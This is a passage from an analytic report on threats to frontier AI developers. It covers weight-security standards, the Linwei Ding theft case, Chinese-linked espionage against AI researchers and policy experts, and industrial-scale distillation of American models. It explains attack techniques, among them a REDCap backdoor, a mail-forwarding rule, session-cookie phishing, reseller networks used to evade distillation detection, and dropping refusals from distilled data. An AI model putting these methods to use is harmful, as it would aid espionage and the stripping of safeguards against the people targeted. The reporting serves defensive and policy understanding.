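Others have since tried to make the fifth level practical to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for AI data centres. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposed a national effort to reach that level. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports his view that a crash programme run by the American government would need the fifth level only against a highly capable rival with its own AI project, such as China. A later RAND report studied how regulators enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and what AI regulators could learn from them.

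Some developers may have been far from this level of security. In a talk called *Security*, a co-author of the new standard said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND's second level, meant to stop a single professional hacker, already forbids that.

### What developers say about state attackers

Big developers have been more willing to describe their defences than to promise they would stop a government. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security measures for its most capable model. These included a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data, which it said took advantage of the weights' size. However, under the policy in force at the time, Anthropic did not claim to protect against state programmes that specifically targeted it.

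Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended roughly the second of RAND's security levels for models that could substantially help hackers, and the fourth for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers. These recommendations were for future models, and Google did not say it had reached the fourth level. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research computers could send data only to approved internet addresses. This makes it harder for an intruder to send weights directly to their own server, but the protection fails if someone can misuse an approved address.

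Outsiders can do little to check any of these statements. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, he asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Khanna's request suggests that even a senior member of the committee didn't have this information.

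### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and so did not steal their weights.

OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but OpenAI has not published its evidence. It also missed the chance to have FBI investigators check that conclusion by comparing the intrusion with others.

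Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, afterwards told the board in a memo that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him for what it said were unrelated reasons, and disputed his description of its security.

### The case of Linwei Ding

An employee committed the best-documented theft from a frontier developer. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, and he continued for about a year. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

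Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists what Ding took: designs for Google's AI chips and for systems built on graphics processors, details of its custom networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. He did not take a model, but these make up much of what a thief with only the weights would lack.

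Accounts differ on the amount of material because the prosecutors' case grew. They first described more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and at the trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes. Ding could have sent that much in less than a minute under a limit of 1 megabit a second, which would hold up a thief of weights for half a year.

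While Ding was copying the files, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge to make it look as though he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

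In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

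The timing of the evidence probably hurt the prosecution. The judge looked at what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. His clearest link to the Chinese government, an application to a state-backed technology talent programme, came later in 2023. The ruling means that prosecutors had not presented enough evidence in the 11-day trial for a reasonable jury to find that Ding had meant to help Chinese officials. It doesn't prove that those officials had no interest in the files.

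On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and exceeded the standard sentencing range of zero to six months. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

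In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The State Department imposed them, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they do not fill the gap the judge found in the espionage case.

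### No confirmed theft by a state

By December 2026, no government, developer or security firm was known to have publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. Alper's report on Khanna's letters describes few known cases of anyone stealing weights.

American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs, rather than stealing the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six companies had done this, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A November report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also describes capabilities extracted from American models, and none of its five main findings mentions stolen weights. Officials trying to alarm the public about Chinese AI would have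 had good reason to mention a theft of weights if they knew of one and could talk about it. But the House report has a classified annex, and an agency that had discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its sources.

The developers' silence is weaker evidence, because OpenAI kept a smaller intrusion from the public for more than a year. Many national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. An intelligence service could secretly use a stolen model for years, and Chinese companies would still have just as much reason to copy American models by distillation if the service didn't share the weights with them.

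## Spying on AI researchers and their institutions

Since 2023, hackers linked to China have targeted AI researchers, the staff of AI companies and people who advise on AI policy. Spies can learn a good deal about AI from these people's email without copying a model. Researchers use email to describe their methods and results, and policy experts use it to discuss which chips China should be allowed to buy.

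### The mail rule at a medical university

*Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes a long espionage campaign by a group that Google calls UNC6508. Its targets included hospitals, universities, military health institutions and regulators in North America, which together employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on research. The three Google researchers traced one intrusion at an unnamed medical research university from start to finish.

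The hackers got in through REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build databases and run surveys. Google could not confirm how they broke into the university's REDCap server in September 2023, but it saw them probing other organisations' servers for old versions of the program. REDCap lets administrators keep an old version running beside the new one, so a university can install every update and still leave a version with known flaws exposed to the internet.

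Three months later the hackers installed INFINITERED, malware written for REDCap, by altering three of REDCap's files. One part recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in, encrypted them, and stored them in REDCap's database among the ordinary records of who was logged in. Another part ran whenever anyone opened a page, and carried out the hackers' commands if the browser's request included a cookie (a small piece of text) that began with a secret string of characters.

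The remaining part of the malware copied the malicious code into the new files whenever an administrator upgraded REDCap, so updating did not remove it. Unlike the SolarWinds hackers, who altered Orion before the company shipped it, UNC6508 altered only its victims' copies of REDCap, so other customers were not at risk. Victims could have found the malicious code by comparing the files on the server with a clean download, much like the check that Lohn wanted for machine learning libraries.

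More than a year after breaking in, the hackers used passwords from REDCap to get into an administrator's account on the university's wider network. This worked because someone had used the same login details in both places. Google recommends a second login step for such accounts, which would have made the stolen password much less useful.

The hackers used the administrator's account to create a content compliance rule. Organisations use these rules to pick out emails that contain certain words, for example to stop staff from sending out patient records. The hackers named their rule "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "Patriot", and it sent a hidden copy of every matching email to a Gmail account they controlled. The rule ran on the mail service, so the hackers did not need malware on anyone's computer. Google had not previously seen a group linked to China steal email in this way.

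The rule is unusually good evidence of what the spies wanted, because they had to specify it in writing. Its nearly 150 keywords covered military strategy, AI research, cyber programmes and medicine, according to Cyber Security News' *PRC-Nexus Hackers Exploit REDCap Servers to Spy on US Medical Research Institutions* (2026). VPNCentral's *PRC-Nexus UNC6508 Hackers Backdoored REDCap Servers* reports that the total includes email addresses and phone numbers, so there were fewer subjects than keywords.

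Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, and spelling mistakes suggest that someone kept the list by hand. One entry was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province starting in July 2025. If the outbreak prompted that entry, the spies were still revising their list almost two years after they broke in.

The rule matched both incoming and outgoing email, and it listed the work addresses of people at defence, technology and medical organisations. If an engineer at an AI company wrote to a colleague at the university, the rule could have copied the message even if the company's own network was secure.

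The hackers tried to look like ordinary American users. They logged in to the administrator's account and the Gmail account only through US internet addresses, including that of a hijacked ASUS router. They got the Gmail account from a service that creates accounts in bulk and used it only to receive the stolen email.

### Fourteen months or twenty-six

Google dates the intrusion from September 2023 to November 2025, about 26 months. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* gives the same dates for the whole campaign. *A hidden hand in the research lab*, from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, also uses them but describes the period as "more than 14 months" of undetected access, which is literally true but badly understates the total. The shorter figure may come from an earlier stage of the intrusion, since Google says the hackers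 went unnoticed for more than a year before they used the stolen passwords.

Twenty-six months is the better figure for the whole intrusion, though it covers only the time between the first and last known activity. Google does not say when the intrusion was discovered. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* reports that Google had been tracking UNC6508 since early 2025. The hackers were therefore still active at the university for months after Google began tracking the group.

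The hackers clearly got into their targets. Google found INFINITERED at "multiple organizations" in the United States and Canada, but did not say how many. The rule at the university gave the hackers a steady supply of email. Google has not published what the emails contained, so outsiders can't tell whether the hackers obtained any valuable AI research. Google notified the victims, disabled the Gmail account and disrupted the servers the group was using.

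Whitsell and colleagues attribute the intrusions to UNC6508 with high confidence, citing shared servers, the repeated use of INFINITERED and the choice of victims. This is good evidence that one group was responsible. The published evidence linking that group to the Chinese government is less direct, and is largely based on the similarity between its interests and those of earlier Chinese state spies. Google named no agency, contractor or person, whereas US prosecutors had named two men and a bureau of the Ministry of State Security in the Cloud Hopper case.

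### How much the group wanted AI research

In June, Google presented AI as one of UNC6508's many interests. SecurityWeek also lists drones, naval equipment, diplomats and military commands. Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive that the group had "a broad scope of objectives", and gave medical research, American defence strategy, and autonomous and uncrewed vehicles as examples.

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote about UNC6508 again on 8 September, in a report on hackers and AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* summarised Google's account by saying that the campaign "specifically targets proprietary AI research" in academic, medical and military institutions. That wording is the magazine's own, and it makes AI sound like UNC6508's main purpose.

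The two descriptions probably refer to much the same campaign, since they share a region and kinds of victim. A report about AI would naturally single out the AI research from a longer list. Google may also have had newer evidence, because the September report covered the second quarter of 2026, while the June timeline ends in November 2025. But the mail rule is the most direct evidence of the group's priorities, and most of its entries concerned defence and technology in general.

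The hackers may have had more than one use for the research. An Infosecurity Magazine overview of Chinese hacking suggests that such thefts are meant to help Chinese developers build models and hackers learn to use them. A hospital's program for reading scans could be useful to a Chinese medical company, though it would do little for a company building a general chatbot. Email about autonomous vehicles could be useful to the Chinese military.

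The September report also described UNC6508's own use of AI. Google suspects that the group ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). In such a setup, the victims pay for the computing, and no AI company can read the hackers' requests or close their account.

This is mainly a case of attackers using AI as a tool. But Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that other attackers broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' AI services, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

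Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as writing that UNC6508 was also "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". This research is closer to Lohn's forecast than the group's theft of email is, because someone who knows a model's weaknesses could attack an organisation that relies on it. But it would also help a hacker who only wanted to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and the quotation does not show which purpose the group had.

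Google also saw other attackers, both spies and extortion gangs, increasingly seek private AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, including those of governments, armed forces and health-care organisations that use AI. The gangs stole models, prompts and source code, and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. Infosecurity Magazine does not attribute these thefts to a state or describe any of the stolen models as a frontier model. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had said it had not seen state-linked groups attack frontier models directly.

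### SugarGh0st and the staff of OpenAI

UNC6508 searched for AI among many other subjects, but an earlier group chose its victims because they worked on AI. In May 2024 the group wrote to a few American experts, claiming to have trouble with an AI tool and asking them to pass questions on to technical staff. The attached file installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives hackers remote control of a computer. SugarGh0st is a variant of Gh0st RAT, an old tool popular with Chinese-speaking hackers.

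The email security company Proofpoint discovered the campaign and called the group behind it UNK_SweetSpecter. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that the group targeted people in universities, government and prominent AI companies, including employees of OpenAI. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the May campaign, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation that it didn't name.

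OpenAI said in October 2024 that the group had emailed its employees at their personal and work addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's security systems had stopped the emails to the work addresses. Neither company reported that the hackers had infected anyone's computer.

The attribution to China is weaker than it is for UNC6508. Proofpoint relied on traces of Chinese language in the malware and said in 2024 that it had no further intelligence to strengthen the case, while OpenAI called the hackers a "suspected" China-based group. Proofpoint also noted that the emails coincided with a Reuters report that the United States was considering limits on Chinese access to advanced AI models. It suggested that hackers might try to steal what Chinese companies could no longer obtain openly. This is a reasonable motive, but it doesn't show that a Chinese group was responsible.

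A successful infection might have given the hackers control of a researcher's computer, and with it code, passwords and internal messages. Operation Aurora began in a similar way, with one Google employee's computer.

### False invitations to policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) identified another group, TA419, that posed as prominent economists and AI experts to steal passwords. In February 2026, the group emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. In the subject line, it asked for feedback on the "Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's model, was being publicly debated at the time.

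From 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that the emails invited people to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

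TA419 began a broad campaign against think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan in April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. The group's known emails about AI policy date from February and July 2026, although some reports give the impression that it had been pursuing AI policy experts since the campaign began.

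The first email contained no link, so a spam filter had little to detect. If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Clicking on a document there brought up a fake browser window, drawn inside the hackers' page, that showed a Microsoft login page.

The hackers' server then passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft in real time. Because the password and one-time code were correct, Microsoft accepted the login and issued a session cookie, which its servers treat as proof that the user has already logged in. The hackers' software was designed to keep a copy of the cookie. It also ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the copy would work for longer.

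A stolen session cookie works much like the tokens that Storm-0558 forged with Microsoft's key, but it opens only one person's account. A one-time code does not prevent the theft, because the victim types it into the hackers' page. Proofpoint instead recommends passkeys, which a browser will use only at the genuine website's address.

News reports on TA419 don't give the total number of targets or mention anyone losing an account. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the hackers as "attempting" to steal access.

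Proofpoint calls the group "China-aligned" and says its work "likely" helps Chinese intelligence understand American AI policy. That judgement fits the group's other disguises, which included web addresses resembling those of the Heritage Foundation (an American think tank), the body that handles Japan's relations with Taiwan, and the Japanese defence minister, Shinjirō Koizumi. But many governments would like to read the targets' email, and Proofpoint's published findings, as reported, don't tie the group to a particular Chinese agency.

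TA419 seems to have been more interested in US policy on AI than in how to build it. Early knowledge of a new export control could let Chinese companies stock up on chips before it took effect. Chinese hackers had shown a similar interest in 2023, when one of the mailboxes Storm-0558 read belonged to Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which administers those controls. Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint analyst who studied TA419, told ITPro that its approach to AI experts was "an extension" of its existing work on defence, energy and foreign policy.

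| Campaign | Known targets | Result | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508, September 2023 to November 2025 | Several organisations in the US and Canada; number unpublished | Copied email from at least one university | High confidence in the group; link to China rests largely on its interests |
| UNK_SweetSpecter, May 2024 | Fewer than ten people in the campaign Proofpoint saw | No reported infection; OpenAI blocked emails to work accounts | Suspected Chinese group |
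| TA419, AI policy emails of February and July 2026 | One analyst in February; number in July unpublished | No reported theft of an account | China-aligned; no agency named |

### Russian hackers and AI

The campaigns in the table have all been linked to China. Russian hackers also target universities and technology companies, but it is harder to tell whether AI is the reason. H-ISAC's *Russian Threat Actor Midnight Blizzard Conducts Large Scale Spearphishing Campaign* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the SVR's hackers posed as Microsoft employees in emails to people in government, universities, defence and non-governmental organisations. Microsoft thought their aim was probably reconnaissance. Such a wide range of targets may well include AI researchers, but without something like UNC6508's list of keywords, an email to a university doesn't show whose work interested the spies.

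The clearest Russian cases involve AI as a tool. Google Cloud reports that APT28, from GRU Unit 26165, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL, which uses a language model to write the commands for finding and copying a victim's documents. The group used it against Ukraine in 2025 and got the commands from an open Chinese model through Hugging Face, the leading distributor of open models. APT28 used Hugging Face as a service and had no need to tamper with it. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* also lists suspected Russia-linked hackers among those using AI in their operations.

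Russian text in a hacker's files is not enough evidence to blame the Russian government. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Google had found a server that used AI models to analyze newly announced software fixes, identify the flaws they corrected, and attack websites that had not yet installed them. A settings file contained comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The report did not link the server to a state, and the operator targeted ordinary websites, not AI research.

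Russia's war against Ukraine gives its intelligence services more urgent work than spying on AI researchers. In May 2025 the United States and its allies warned that GRU Unit 26165 was targeting Western logistics and technology companies involved in sending aid to Ukraine. The SVR traditionally collects foreign governments' secrets. These priorities would explain why Russian services might put less effort into stealing AI research than Chinese services do, but they are not evidence that Russia has no interest in it.

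Russia would also find stolen research harder to use than China would. It has far fewer advanced chips and no AI developer of comparable standing, so it could not easily turn a new training method into a competitive model. These shortages matter less for research with a direct military use. Both armies in Ukraine use AI to help guide drones, and the companies that write that software are obvious targets for the GRU.

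## Copying models through their public interfaces

Customers who buy access to a model can copy some of its abilities by sending it questions, collecting the answers, and training their own model on the pairs. AI engineers call this distillation. It is a form of the model extraction that Lohn described in 2020, and customers can do it through an account without breaking into the developer's systems. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese AI developers of doing it on an industrial scale.

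### How distillation works

One model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to a 2015 paper by Google researchers, who designed it for image and speech recognition. In that version, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible answer. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 97% and Sydney 2%, and the student would learn from both numbers.

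A chatbot's customer usually sees only the word "Canberra", so the student has to learn from text. If the question is x and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the earlier tokens. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Developers use the same loss to train on any other text, so distillation needs no special software.

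Copying a model doesn't always take much data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to retrain a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes the project.

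The most useful responses for training a student model include the teacher model's reasoning. A student trained only on the final answer to a hard maths problem learns little about how to solve the next one, but the steps show it a method. Developers therefore often hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a summary.

A teacher can also score several of the student's answers to each question, and training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Or the teacher can write thousands of practice problems, such as programming tasks that a computer can check. A student trained on such problems can in principle become better at them than its teacher.

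Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Toner gives Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

### How it differs from stealing weights

Distillation yields less than stealing a model's weights, which gives the thief everything the model can do. It copies only the abilities that the distiller's questions draw out, and only as well as the student model can learn them. Toner says distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, but can let a developer speed up or skip parts of training. The distiller still needs a good pretrained model, skilled engineers and plenty of chips.

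The largest set of campaigns that Anthropic has described involved about 16 million exchanges. If we assume 1,000 tokens per answer, the answers would total about 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but a very large amount for the later stages of training.

The same answers would take up about 64 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights of a trillion-weight model. Limits on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights by months do little to prevent this kind of copying, because the developer sells the answers.

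Safeguards may not carry over to the student. A distiller can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data, whereas someone who steals the weights has to retrain the model to remove them. The victim is slightly better off than after a theft of weights because it can close the distiller's accounts and protect its next model, though it can't recover the answers the distiller already has.

### What the companies reported

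In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts.

Accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

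Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

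This is fairly strong evidence, though outsiders can't examine the account records. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports American export controls on chips. It used its findings to argue for stronger defences and continued controls. But OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month. According to Just Security, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

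In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The distillers tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its ability to reason in languages other than English. Google said its systems had noticed the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It didn't name the distillers or their country, and said private companies and researchers worldwide were making such attempts.

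In September Google described a campaign of more than 100 million prompts, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese news report. That is a thousand times as many prompts as in the February campaign, but distillation may not have grown that much in seven months, because Google had presented the February campaign as an example and never said it was the largest.

| Source | Accused | Reported scale |
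|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Unnamed | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Google, September 2026 | Unnamed | Over 100 million prompts |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic found.

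### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US government published its most detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

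The agencies described a grey market of resellers that hide where requests come from. They said the Chinese trade calls these resellers "transfer stations". Companies also shared pools of premium subscriptions and spread their requests over several providers, so that no provider saw the whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs of this activity, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately.

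The agencies' suggested defences include giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, such as ones with correct information but inconsistent style or reasoning. This amounts to data poisoning by the model's owner and could make the student model worse. However, honest customers mistaken for distillers would also get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because they might otherwise publish misleading results.

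### Dates that don't match

The advisory's most specific claim is that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. It later released new versions under similar names, which might explain why some of the later models are on the list. The table gives the first DeepSeek release that could plausibly have used each model.

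| American model on the list | Public release | First DeepSeek release it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later, at the earliest |
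| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never released models under those names, so the agencies probably meant the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

Later versions therefore explain how DeepSeek could have used all 12 models, but they don't explain the agencies' dates. Nobody could have bought access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in mid-2025, and GPT-5 fits only if August counts as the middle of the year. Developers sometimes let outsiders test unreleased models, but an organised campaign through such tests seems unlikely. The simplest explanation is that the campaign continued until late 2025 and the agencies gave the wrong end date.

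The mistake matters more for their claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3. At most three of the 12 models were available when DeepSeek trained the original V3, so most of the list is irrelevant to that cost.

Moonshot's list is odd too, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt. Using that model is poor evidence of taking restricted technology. These oddities are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details without other evidence, but they don't show that the main accusation is false, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI had independently made similar accusations.

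### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main factor, though she says public information doesn't show how large its effect is. She warns against basing policy on the idea that China can only copy. Toner leads CSET, which published Lohn's brief, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, so she has no obvious reason to play down a threat to American developers.

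A US government centre rated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the most capable open model so far for cyber operations, but it is hard to separate what Z.AI copied from what it achieved through its own skill. Anthropic said the company had extracted hacking skills from leading American models to develop it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. *GLM-5.3*, from the researcher's newsletter Interconnects, gives the simpler explanation that Z.AI is very good at its work. The two accounts may both be right, because Z.AI built GLM-5.3 by giving an existing model much more training in the later stages, where answers distilled from other models would be most useful.

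The timing suggests that distillation from Claude Fable 5 contributed only to the later training of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by July the White House was accusing Moonshot of copying the model. A few weeks would be enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the final stages of training, but not to train a large model from the beginning.

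On 12 October, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic stopped customers from editing the history of a conversation, kept older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and began charging for some malicious requests even when it blocked them. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

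The percentages are Anthropic's own and cover only reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers. They may also have moved to other companies' models, a possibility Anthropic gave as a reason for its competitors to adopt similar measures. The company says its detector wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly flag almost 100,000 of them.

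Six weeks later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is the best evidence so far that Chinese developers depend to some extent on American models, but it comes from a single anonymous source. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

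Chips seem to matter at least as much as copied answers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Losing that access would hardly cause such a long delay if answers from American models could replace most of the training.

### China's reply

Chinese officials have defended distillation and rejected the accusations. When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* reports that in the same month China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards and "artificial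 intelligence hegemonism". CNN reported that, after the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

The technique is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it sounds. Many Chinese models are free to download, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

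Breaking those restrictions is a breach of contract, but it is unclear whether it is also a crime. Distillation itself is legal. Toner says using it to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but a developer would have to argue that answers it sells to millions of people are secret. Using fake accounts may be easier to prosecute than the copying.

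### Threats of sanctions

A member of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web, and a House committee advanced it a week later. The bill would create a public list of distillers and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memo reported by PBS News (2026). He promised to share intelligence with American companies and look for ways to hold distillers accountable.

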